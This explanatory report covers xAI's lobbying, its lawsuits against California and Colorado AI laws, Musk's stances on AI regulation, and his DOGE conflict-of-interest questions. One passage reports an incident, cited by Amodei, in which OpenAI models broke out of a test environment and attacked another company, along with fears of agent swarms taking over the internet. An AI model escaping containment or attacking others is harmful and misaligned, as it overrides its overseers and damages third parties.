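# xAI and the US government: Elon Musk's AI-risk advocacy, his DOGE role and federal contracts

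## xAI and the people who represent it to governments

xAI is an American artificial intelligence company, the maker of the Grok models and of the chatbot built on them. Elon Musk, who also runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, founded it in 2023 with a team that included Greg Yang, formerly of Microsoft, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Co-Founder Yang Leaves Musk’s Startup After Lyme Diagnosis* (2026). In March 2025 it merged with X, the social network once called Twitter, as Fortune (2026) recounts. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and the business took the name SpaceXAI on July 6. Another change may follow. Constantin (2026), in *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump’s AI order*, reports that Musk promised the new name on October 4, days after President Trump told federal agencies to write "superintelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".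 Musk gave no date. The courts still hear the company's cases under the name xAI, and that name serves for the business throughout.

Most large AI developers keep a government relations office. Its lobbyists meet legislators and officials, its policy staff write comments on draft rules, and its lawyers handle regulators' questions and investigations. In the second quarter of 2026, lobbyists for Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, met members of the House and Senate and officials at the White House and the Commerce Department. They discussed export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, among other subjects, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

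OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is a fair example of a company with a full policy office. Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* reports that its global affairs team added three people for state policy alone, one each for the Northeast, the Southeast and state cyber defence. The strategy that Chris Lehane, the company's top lobbyist, has for them is "reverse federalism", in which large states adopt similar rules that become a national standard in practice while Congress fails to act. Axios credits OpenAI with influencing the AI transparency laws of California and New York. Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026) reports that OpenAI also pays outside firms, including DLA Piper and Akin Gump.

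### Lawyers, a spokeswoman and two job adverts

The people on the public record at xAI are mostly lawyers, and they have not stayed long. Robert Keele, previously general counsel at Airbus's Silicon Valley incubator, became xAI's first head of legal in May 2024. He left in August 2025, citing his two small children and some "daylight between" his worldview and Musk's. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Names Former Rocket Scientist New Legal Affairs Head* (2025) reports that his successor, Lily Lim, navigated spacecraft for NASA before turning to privacy and intellectual property law. Lim left after a few months. Neither she nor Keele had made a career in government affairs.

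James Burnham, a former Supreme Court clerk and partner at the law firm Jones Day, served in 2025 as general counsel of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, which Musk led in practice. According to Bravender's *Ex-DOGE attorney joins Musk AI firm* (2025), that job ended in June and he joined xAI as general counsel in November. In between, he launched an AI think tank. Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk’s Boring Company, xAI Get In-House Legal Overhaul* (2025) reports that he is xAI's third top lawyer since that summer and is also responsible for X. At least half a dozen other lawyers left within a few months, while xAI prepared to merge its legal staff into X's larger department.

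Of the people at xAI, Katie Miller came closest to doing public affairs work. She had advised Musk at DOGE, and her husband Stephen is Trump's deputy chief of staff. In July 2025 she emailed reporters from an xAI address to announce that the health department in Shelby County, Tennessee, had granted a permit for gas turbines at the company's Memphis data centre. Mathews (2025), in *Katie Miller—who left Trump’s White House with Elon Musk—surfaces at xAI*, calls the email a rarity, since Musk disbanded the media teams at all his companies years ago. Miller did not answer questions about her work for xAI, so her title and duties there remain unclear. She stopped working full-time for Musk that August to start a podcast.

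Two undated xAI job adverts describe roles that involve dealing with governments. *Manager, Government Affairs* advertises a post in Brussels leading government relations across the European Union. The duties range from reporting on draft legislation to scheduling, and the advert refers to "X's policy and business goals" but does not mention Grok. *Member of Technical Staff* seeks engineers in Washington for a "newly formed" team that connects Grok to the systems of civilian agencies and of state and local governments. These engineers would talk to officials every week, but about software, as part of the sale of Grok for Government, xAI's public-sector product line. Neither advert shows whether anyone took the job.

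The current holders of these posts are therefore only partly known. Burnham was last confirmed as general counsel in December 2025, two months before SpaceX bought xAI. It is unclear whether he kept the job inside SpaceX, or whether anyone there runs policy specifically for the AI business.

### What the lobbying filings show

Federal law requires companies that lobby Congress or the executive branch to report their lobbying spending each quarter. *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), by Issue One, a group that campaigns against money in politics, covers April to June 2026 and lists X but not xAI or SpaceX. For January to March, the OpenAI and Anthropic figures come from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), and the X figure comes from the Revolving Door Project, a campaign group critical of Musk.

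| Federal lobbying, 2026 | January–March | April–June |
|---|---|---|
| X | $190,000 | $190,000 |
| OpenAI | $1.0 million | $1.2 million |
| Anthropic | $1.6 million | $1.97 million |

In the second quarter, Anthropic spent about ten times as much as X, and OpenAI about six times as much. The rivals' budgets were growing, while X's stayed almost flat, at $720,000 for all of 2025, or $180,000 a quarter. Later figures also show growth among the rivals. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), puts combined spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia at about $7.5 million for July to September, 23% more than in the previous quarter. That growth rate implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but Issue One's figures for the three companies add up to $4.4 million. POGO must be counting more broadly than Issue One, so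 the two series should not be joined.

X's lobbying total is only a rough measure of xAI's. The Revolving Door Project lists AI matters, including data centre infrastructure and consumer product safety, among the subjects of X's lobbying, but a social network also has many other interests in Washington. SpaceX lobbies under its own registration, so the X figure is a minimum for the merged group.

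A larger gap in the lobbying reports concerns Musk himself. The law treats an employee as a lobbyist only if that person makes more than one lobbying contact and spends at least a fifth of their working time for the client on lobbying over a quarter. A founder who occasionally calls the president falls below that threshold, so no filing has to name him or list his requests. The Revolving Door Project repeats an allegation that Musk was among the technology leaders who talked Trump out of an order placing modest rules on frontier models, the most capable AI systems of the day. The lobbying reports would look the same whether or not he did. Axios wrote in January 2026 that, because the White House is driving AI policy, AI companies may gain more influence by donating to political committees or to the president's ballroom than by paying lobbyists.

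### The safety framework and the European code

xAI has put some positions to regulators in writing. It published a draft risk management framework in February 2025 and a fuller version that August, setting out how it would test models for dangerous abilities and when it would release them. One threshold in the August version concerns honesty. It uses MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise treats as true, and it accepts a model whose dishonesty rate is below one in two. A model that lied in four such tests out of ten would pass.

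In July 2025 xAI said it would sign only the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code is voluntary, and developers who sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its other chapters cover transparency and copyright. xAI described the copyright provisions as over-reach and other requirements as harmful to innovation. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the whole code. xAI must still meet the Act's transparency and copyright duties, and has to show by other means that it does.

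### Two lawsuits against state laws

On December 29, 2025, xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, over AB 2013, a state law that requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post a high-level summary of the datasets behind their systems. The law took effect three days later. In its complaint, xAI objected to a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argued that datasets are valuable because competitors cannot see them, according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists claims under the First Amendment (which protects against compelled speech), the Fifth (which bars the taking of property without compensation) and the Fourteenth.

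In the first ruling, on March 5, 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case runs, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. The judge criticized xAI's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals about the AI model development industry", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). xAI could still offer more specific evidence at trial. The company appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and the law has stayed in force in the meantime. The Knight Institute, a free speech centre at Columbia University, filed a brief with the appeals court in support of transparency on July 22, according to its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026).

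xAI fared better in Colorado. The state's AI Act, SB 24-205, required developers of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, for example in hiring or housing. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, xAI sued the state's attorney general, Philip Weiser, on April 9, 2026. The company argued that the law would force it to alter what its models express to suit the state's views on race, sex and other protected categories. Chambers' *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law* describes this as a claim of both viewpoint discrimination and compelled speech.

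Two weeks later the Justice Department moved to join the suit on xAI's side, with an equal protection claim. The department argued that Colorado's law required companies to prevent even unintended differences in outcome between groups, yet exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity. A White House order of December 2025 had already directed the attorney general to challenge state AI laws.

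Colorado then agreed to delay enforcement. Under an April 27 order, the state will not punish violations until two weeks after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). xAI is delaying that request until Colorado finishes writing rules under the Act or any law that replaces it, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*.

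On May 14, Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which replaces the state AI law's "high-risk" framework with notice and documentation duties and consumer rights that apply when automated tools materially influence important decisions about people. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's suit, which was still pending when Polis signed, delays it. EPIC, a privacy group that defends state AI laws, concedes that the new statute removes many of the disputed provisions and may make some or all of xAI's claims moot.

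xAI thus got a pause in enforcement, and within five weeks of its complaint the law it had attacked was gone. How much of that the lawsuit caused is hard to say. Colorado's legislature had amended the Act before, and Polis had publicly backed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The suit and the Justice Department's support for it added pressure on a law that was already losing its defenders.

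### Is the operation thin?

X spends a small fraction of what its rivals spend on federal lobbying. The legal leadership changed twice within four months of 2025, and the one visible post in Brussels was for X. State lobbying also looks small. The Revolving Door Project finds two registered lobbyists for X in Tennessee and one in Mississippi, both states where xAI runs plants, while OpenAI was hiring regional heads.

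xAI's litigation effort is substantial. The company challenged two states in court within four months, and X's lawyers sometimes argue cases themselves instead of hiring a firm. The Justice Department has also helped. Besides supporting xAI in the Colorado case, it asked a federal court to dismiss a suit by the civil rights organisation NAACP over air pollution and missing permits at the plants in Tennessee and Mississippi. Musk also represents the company himself at times. On September 29, 2026, he was one of six technology leaders who signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside audits for frontier models.

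The merger has given xAI potential access to a larger Washington operation. In January 2026, just before the purchase, the US Senate register of lobbyists listed SpaceX with its own office on F Street and described its business as "commercial space launch transportation", though the office's work may have changed since. SpaceX has since won at least one large regulatory decision about AI. In November the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses satellites, authorised it to launch up to a million orbiting data centres for AI by 2040, according to MadRobot's *SpaceX wins US approval to launch 1 million AI data centre satellites* (2026). But SpaceX has long dealt with satellite licensing, which is very different from the rules on training data, discrimination and model testing that xAI has been fighting or negotiating. There is still no evidence that the F Street staff have taken up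 those subjects.

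## What Musk has asked governments to do about AI

Musk began asking governments to act on AI more than eight years before he founded xAI. At a Massachusetts Institute of Technology symposium in October 2014, he called AI probably humanity's biggest existential threat. He said he was increasingly inclined to think there should be some regulatory oversight, perhaps both national and international, but he didn't propose a specific law or agency.

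Musk was more definite in July 2017, when he addressed a meeting of US state governors in Rhode Island. He argued that governments usually regulate a technology only after it has done a lot of damage, and that this would be too late with AI. He wanted an agency that would first learn what developers were doing and then write rules. Doug Ducey, then governor of Arizona, objected to regulating something before anyone knew what they were dealing with. Musk replied that the first job would be to find that out.

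In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit to which he had donated. It asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not stop, and also called for dedicated regulators, outside audits and legal liability for harm. Musk had incorporated xAI in Nevada on March 9, about two weeks before the letter came out.

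In September 2023, two months after announcing xAI, Musk attended a closed Senate forum on AI and told reporters that the industry needed a referee, as sports do. The regulator he was asking for would by then have overseen his own company too. None of these appeals committed him to supporting a specific bill.

### SB 1047

California's SB 1047, written by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models whose training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered versions of those models that another company had trained further, if the extra training used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

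The bill would have required a developer, before training a covered model, to write a safety plan, protect the model against theft and be able to shut it down completely. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or enable "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a weapon or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill would have barred release if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained. Developers would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours and not punish whistleblowers.

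OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did several Californian Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. They argued that it would drive developers out of the state, discourage the release of open models and settle a matter that should be left to Congress. Anthropic asked for amendments and, after getting many of them, told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

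On August 26, 2024, Musk wrote on X that it was "a tough call" but that California should probably pass SB 1047, an AI safety bill. He said he had advocated regulating AI for over 20 years, as with any product that might endanger the public. xAI does not appear to have taken a position, but its safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, directs the Center for AI Safety, whose advocacy arm co-sponsored the bill.

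Of all Musk's interventions, his endorsement of the bill is the best evidence that he will accept binding rules on his own business, because the bill would very probably have bound xAI. That summer the company had switched on a cluster of 100,000 chips in Memphis, enough to train models above both thresholds. Musk may also have welcomed the bill because OpenAI, which he was suing at the time, disliked it.

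Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that it regulated models based on their size and cost, even though smaller models might be just as dangerous in sensitive uses. A year later California enacted SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents but leaves out the vetoed bill's shutdown and audit requirements.

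### The cancelled signing of May 21, 2026

In spring 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because it was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. The White House responded with a draft executive order, which leaked. Most of the draft told federal agencies to strengthen their own computer defences (Frazier and Rozenshtein, *AI Governance by Phone Call*, 2026).

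Under one section of the draft, a developer could ask the government whether a new model was powerful enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The National Security Agency would set the threshold through classified tests. The developer could then let officials and "trusted partners" look for weaknesses in the model for up to 90 days before release. Taking part was voluntary, and the draft expressly ruled out any mandatory licence or permit.

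On May 20 the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing the next afternoon. Frazier and Rozenshtein do not list xAI among the invitees. The White House canceled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Trump said that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

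The press accounts agree that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March, raised objections with the president. *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026) cites a senior White House official and two other people as sources for this. Sacks reportedly feared that a voluntary review could later become mandatory.

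News reports differ on how much Musk influenced Trump's decision not to sign the AI executive order. According to *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026), the Washington Post reported that last-minute calls from Musk, Sacks and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, persuaded Trump not to sign. *Silicon override* (2026), which appears to be a reprint of the Post's story, cites three unnamed people who said the technology leaders had warned Trump that vetting could hold back a technology central to the economy. Semafor also credits the three men, and adds that they found sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* places all three conversations between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, but one of its sources said the main reason for the delay was that Trump "just hates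 regulation".

Musk called the Post's account false. He wrote on X, "I still don't know what was in that executive order", and added that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign. Meta said much the same about Zuckerberg.

So Musk concedes that he talked to Trump, and the dispute is about when. The times Axios gives cannot settle it, since Trump could have decided on Thursday morning and talked to Musk shortly afterwards. The Post and Semafor contradict Musk, but their sources are anonymous, and nobody has published a call record. The evidence against Sacks is much stronger than that against Musk.

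Musk may have helped to stop the order, which was delayed for 12 days. Executives at several of the largest AI companies told the administration that it could not put the matter off forever, according to *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Officials worked through a weekend, and Trump approved it that Monday night, once he felt that enough of the industry accepted a 30-day window. The White House issued the order on June 2.

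The opponents therefore got the review shortened from 90 days to 30, but the voluntary system survived. Anthropic and OpenAI had favoured such a system from the start, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026). Outsiders cannot judge how demanding the system is. The administration declined to publish the finished framework when it reviewed it with AI companies in August, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

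### The industry-funded standards body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a more permanent arrangement. A new body, funded by the AI companies and overseen by the government, would test frontier models before release. He based the idea on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. Reviews would be voluntary at first.

Musk called the Hassabis plan "a good starting point". The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* compares the plans of other AI leaders. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a federal agency that could block releases, as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground aircraft. OpenAI's Sam Altman preferred an international forum like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Critics were already warning that only big laboratories could afford heavy certification, so safety rules might entrench them.

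The White House took up the idea and drafted an executive order creating a self-regulatory organisation for frontier developers. The draft had stalled by late August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Zuckerberg had discussed it with Trump in the week of August 17. *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (The News International, 2026), which relays a Business Insider story, reports that Trump placed the call and that Zuckerberg asked for appointees who shared Trump's light-touch approach but did not ask him to scrap the plan. Curi (2026), in *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop*, reports that in early September officials were still debating the body and Sacks publicly opposed any new AI regulator.

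The Wall Street Journal reported on September 17 that Musk, Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had each urged Trump to drop a proposed private body to oversee AI, arguing that it would concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Hindustan Times also ran the report, as *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026). The Journal relied on several unnamed sources, according to a Korean summary, *젠슨황·저커버그·머스크, 트럼프 설득해 AI규제기구 무산* (권, 2026). A second Korean summary, *젠슨황·머스크, AI 빅3 주도 '민간 감독 기구' 설립 무산시켜* (정, 2026), adds that the men questioned how the body would be made up and run, and leaned towards keeping existing regulation.

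Retellings differ on when this happened. *Gang of 3* (Duprey, 2026) describes separate phone calls in the previous week, while 정 describes separate meetings over several weeks. Musk does not appear to have issued a denial, as he did in May, but that is weak evidence that the story is true.

It is also uncertain how much Musk influenced the outcome. The draft order had stalled before the calls that Duprey describes. Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted more oversight, but Sacks opposed it and Trump had never shown much liking for regulation. Musk may have helped to end a plan that was already in trouble. Meanwhile, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI discussed setting up a standards body among themselves, according to *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026).

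### The call to slow down and the White House accord

On September 1, Musk told G20 ministers by video that the European Union's technology policy "inhibits progress". He also urged countries outside China to develop new energy sources for data centres. At the same meeting, Hassabis asked the ministers to set up safety tests for AI, according to Insurance Journal's *US Urges Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation at G20 Tech Meeting* (2026).

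On September 12 Amodei published an essay arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly. He had in mind an incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked another company, and he feared that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months. Amodei promised to give outside evaluators the same access as an Anthropic employee and called for common safety standards. He also asked Washington for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could coordinate (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*).

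Musk endorsed Anthropic chief Dario Amodei's call for an AI slowdown, writing "Dario is right" on X. Altman also agreed and said OpenAI would accept similar outside oversight. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports no such promise from Musk. If Duprey's dates are right, Musk endorsed the slowdown within days of urging Trump to abandon the body that might have supervised it.

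Trump rejected the idea the next day. He told reporters that "negative forces" were bringing up things that would not happen, and that he wanted to keep America's lead over China. He soon called AI risks a hoax and said he was a sufficient guardrail himself, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026).

On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. The plaintiffs count Musk's three-word comment as part of that agreement. Whatever its merits, the suit shows why Amodei wanted the waiver.

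On September 29, Musk signed a voluntary White House accord alongside Trump, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Huang, Google's Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Outside auditors are to check that each company's internal controls work, and a committee of the company's board is to review their reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) point out in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, as Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* notes. The accord's text allows that the steps might one day become law.

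Musk seems to have had little to do with writing the accord. Zuckerberg conceived it at a state dinner the week before and then drafted it, according to reports gathered in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. The accord created no shared body with the power to hold back a model, which suited anyone who feared a regulator run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

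There is no sign that xAI slowed down. On an August 4 earnings call, Musk said SpaceX believed it was building AI computing capacity faster than anyone else, with a tentative target of 20 gigawatts by the end of 2027. Duprey reports that SpaceX invested $18.37 billion in the quarter, including $15.83 billion in AI computing. No announcement after September 12 reversed those plans. By contrast, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model on September 28 over safety concerns.

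xAI has fallen behind, but not by choice. In July Musk conceded that "no company has released a model as good as" Anthropic's best, according to Zimmermann (2026), in *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner*. In November he reportedly renamed his engineers' group chat "Sell Compute Because We Can't Compete", a jibe at a business that rents data centre capacity to Anthropic and Google. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026) presents this as criticism of slow progress, which is hard to square with a deliberate pause.

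### The charge of inconsistency

Critics can point to conflicts between what Musk has asked for and what he has done. He has called for a referee since 2017, yet when the White House came close to appointing one, he reportedly told the president not to. He signed a letter asking for a pause just after incorporating an AI company, and he backed a slowdown while expanding his data centres. The timing also suits his business, because a general slowdown would give xAI time to catch up, while a testing body led by the front-runners could make that harder.

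When Musk launched xAI in July 2023, he explained why he was building AI despite his warnings about it. He said that he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but that this was unrealistic, so he preferred to take part and try to make it turn out well. To make AI safe, he proposed building one that seeks the truth and is intensely curious, which he argued would find humanity too interesting to destroy. In 2025 he said that AI was coming whether or not he took part, so he would rather participate than watch.

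That argument makes it reasonable for a developer to keep building while sincerely asking for a pause, because if one company stops alone, its rivals carry on and the risk hardly changes. But it gives Musk no reason to oppose common rules. It makes them more valuable, because only they can stop all the companies at once.

A better reply is that someone can want regulation and still object to a particular regulator, such as one influenced by their competitors. Musk's reported complaint about the standards body was of this kind, and independent critics had warned of capture in July. Calling something "a good starting point" also doesn't commit anyone to the final design. His support for SB 1047 fits this reading too, since the state would have enforced that law and no competitor would have had a say.

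The reply is weak because Musk has not proposed a regulator he would prefer. The plan he praised in July already included industry funding, so the risk of capture was visible then. If his only objection was to the influence of three rivals, he could have asked for a government tester or for seats reserved for smaller companies. Instead he signed an accord under which the companies police themselves. The May order is even harder to explain this way because it put federal agencies in charge of the review, so his defence there depends entirely on the denial.

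Much of the charge of hypocrisy therefore rests on private conversations that only unnamed people have described. Musk's public record is more mixed than hypocritical. He endorsed one strict bill that would have applied to xAI. Since then, he has criticised European rules, and xAI has challenged two state laws in court. He has not publicly backed a specific binding rule that a government was about to adopt since August 2024.

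## Musk's DOGE role and the conflict-of-interest question

Musk held a government post from January to May 2025. President Trump created DOGE by executive order on January 20, his first day back in office. The order renamed a White House technology unit, the US Digital Service, and set up a temporary organisation alongside it. DOGE then sent staff into departments, where they took control of data, cut jobs and worked to dissolve whole agencies, according to *Duplicitous Oligarch Grifting Endlessly*, a hostile account by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen.

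DOGE claimed to have ended more than 13,440 contracts, 15,887 grants and 264 leases. According to *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts* (Mathews, 2025), DOGE put the savings at $190 billion by July 2025 but had reportedly given no evidence for 40% of the cuts. House Oversight Democrats call its savings estimates wildly inaccurate. Musk later called the effort only "somewhat successful".

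Musk's role was disputed from the start. In February 2025 a White House official told a federal court that Musk was a senior adviser to the president, did not work for DOGE and had no authority to make government decisions. Two weeks later Trump told Congress that Musk headed DOGE.

Musk was a special government employee, a temporary official who may serve no more than 130 days in any 365. According to Public Citizen, a day counts if the government pays the person for it or if they do more than trivial work. Musk left on May 30, about 130 calendar days after the inauguration. Employees of his companies stayed on in federal agencies, according to ProPublica's *Elon Musk’s Demolition Crew*. DOGE's general counsel, James Burnham, later became general counsel at xAI.

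### What the ethics rules required of him

As a special government employee, Musk could keep outside businesses, and he kept his stake in xAI. But the main criminal conflict-of-interest law, section 208 of the federal criminal code, still applied to him. It bans officials from taking part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances, or those of a company they run. Particular matters include contracts, investigations and rules aimed at one industry, but usually not broad policies such as shrinking the federal workforce. The penalty is up to a year in prison, or five years if the breach is wilful.

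The White House told the court that Musk had no power to decide anything, but the law could still apply to what he recommended, because giving advice counts as taking part.

The usual way to comply is recusal, which means staying out of the matter. Karoline Leavitt, the White House press secretary, said in February 2025 that Musk would excuse himself if he came across a conflict, which left him to decide whether he had one. The White House published no list of subjects he had to avoid, and it is not known whether he ever recused himself from any matter involving xAI.

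The person who appointed an official can also grant a written waiver after finding that the official's financial interest is too small to affect their work. That finding would have been hard to justify for Musk's interests in his companies. No waiver for him has become public.

The third safeguard is financial disclosure. Senior officials normally publish their assets, but an unpaid special government employee files a confidential form that only ethics officials see. The White House said Musk would file confidentially. Much about his holdings was public anyway, but outsiders could not see what advice the ethics officials gave him or whether he followed it.

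CBS News' *DOGE meets with Pentagon officials to plan cuts* noted that Musk insisted he had no conflict of interest when DOGE began work at the Pentagon that February. In April, House Oversight Democrats (2025) wrote to the Pentagon's acting general counsel, accusing Musk of steering billions of taxpayer dollars towards his own interests. A June 2025 report by Senator Warren's office said that some of his acts may have violated the conflict-of-interest ban and that others broke only norms. It also said that his companies had faced at least $2.37 billion in potential liability from federal enforcement before Trump took office, and that many of those cases had since stalled or ended.

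Prosecutors have not charged Musk. That is weak evidence that he complied with section 208, because only the Justice Department can prosecute violations, and it answers to the president who appointed him. In February 2025, Trump also removed the director of the Office of Government Ethics, which oversees the disclosure system.

### Grok in the agencies

The most direct link between DOGE and xAI's business is DOGE staff's reported use of Grok. Reuters reported in April 2025, citing one person with direct knowledge, that DOGE had "heavily" deployed Grok in its cost-cutting work. On May 23, it reported that three people said DOGE was using a customised version of Grok to analyse government data, and two said DOGE staff had told Department of Homeland Security officials to use Grok, although the department had not approved it.

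A department spokesperson denied that DOGE had pushed employees to use any particular tool, but the denial did not address DOGE's own use of Grok. Musk, the White House and xAI did not comment. Reuters could not find out what data went into Grok or how DOGE had set it up, and no document confirming the account has come out since.

Even if the report is right, it does not show that Musk broke the law. Section 208 would cover him if he personally took part in choosing Grok, but none of the sources said he had. Section 208 would cover a DOGE employee who promoted Grok only if that person had a financial interest in xAI.

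The better documented cases of AI use at DOGE involve other companies' technology. According to the Revolving Door Project, DOGE affiliates at the federal personnel office used Meta's Llama model to look for disloyalty in employees' emails. At the Education Department, they analysed spending with AI hosted on Microsoft's Azure service.

### Government data

An AI company could gain a great deal from using federal records as training data. AI companies have all collected much the same material from the public internet, but tax, health and benefits files are closed to them. Musk wanted to merge the government's separate databases into one, which he said would expose waste and fraud. Critics feared that AI models would get access to the private information in the combined database.

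House Oversight Democrats say that DOGE broke privacy and cybersecurity laws to get access to agency data. In January 2026, the Justice Department admitted to a court that DOGE staff at the Social Security Administration had shared data through an outside server that the agency had not approved. It said the agency could not tell exactly what they had shared.

None of this shows that federal data reached xAI. The server had no known connection with the company, and no whistleblower or court filing has described Grok being trained on government records. But the lapse shows that agencies could not always track what DOGE staff did with agency data, so the lack of evidence is less reassuring than it would be if the agencies had kept good logs.

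### Cuts at the standards agency

In February 2025, Axios and Fortune reported that DOGE planned to dismiss as many as 500 people at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), including most of the staff of the US AI Safety Institute. The institute, set up in late 2023, tested frontier models for dangerous abilities. It had testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic but could not block a model's release.

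The reported plan was part of a government-wide drive to dismiss probationary employees, who are easier to remove because they are new to their jobs. Young organisations have many such employees, which may explain why the institute was so exposed even if no one had singled it out. NIST dismissed dozens of probationary staff that March, but the institute survived. In June the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it a mission that put less weight on safety.

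xAI did not obviously stand to gain. Weaker federal testing would have spared every developer some scrutiny, and the two companies with agreements were xAI's rivals. There is also no published evidence that Musk took part in the decision. He still had a conflict of interest, because he headed an AI company while leading a campaign that threatened the office responsible for testing AI.

### Senator Blumenthal's letters to xAI

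Richard Blumenthal, the senior Democrat on the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, wrote to xAI on February 5, 2025, and sent similar letters to Musk's other businesses. He asked how xAI was managing conflicts of interest involving Musk and its other staff, and asked it to preserve all records about DOGE. He was concerned that Musk's two roles could give xAI an advantage over competitors and improper influence over the agencies that oversee it.

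Robert Keele, then xAI's head of legal, replied on February 14 with a few short paragraphs, most of them about Grok and its potential. He wrote that xAI had no reason to believe it was breaking the laws that applied to its business. His only comment on Musk's position was, "Laws applicable to those serving in the executive branch are outside our ken." He did not say whether any xAI employee was working for DOGE or whether the company would keep the records.

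Musk's other companies also said little, but some said more than xAI. The Boring Company, his tunnelling business, confirmed that some current and former employees had joined DOGE's work. X denied trying to use DOGE to gain unlawful access to proprietary government data. Keele gave no such assurance for xAI, which had a more obvious use for the data. xAI and X merged the following month.

Blumenthal wrote a second letter on February 25, which the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2025) published with the companies' replies attached. He called xAI's answer "blatantly, brazenly unresponsive and inadequate" and argued that the reported NIST cuts disproved any claim that DOGE's work was separate from xAI's business. He set a deadline of March 4, but no reply from xAI has become public.

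xAI replied to the first letter but did not answer its questions. It did not have to, because Republicans controlled the subcommittee and Blumenthal could not issue a subpoena on his own. xAI has therefore never publicly described any safeguard between its business and Musk's government work. Its silence is not evidence of wrongdoing, since lawyers routinely tell companies to volunteer nothing to a hostile senator.

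### The rift and the reconciliation

Musk and Trump fell out less than a week after Musk left the government. In early June 2025, Musk attacked the president's tax and spending bill, and the two argued on social media. Trump threatened to cancel the government contracts of all Musk's companies. Musk said he would retire SpaceX's Dragon capsule, which was then NASA's main way of getting astronauts to and from the International Space Station, but withdrew the threat within hours. He later threatened to start a political party.

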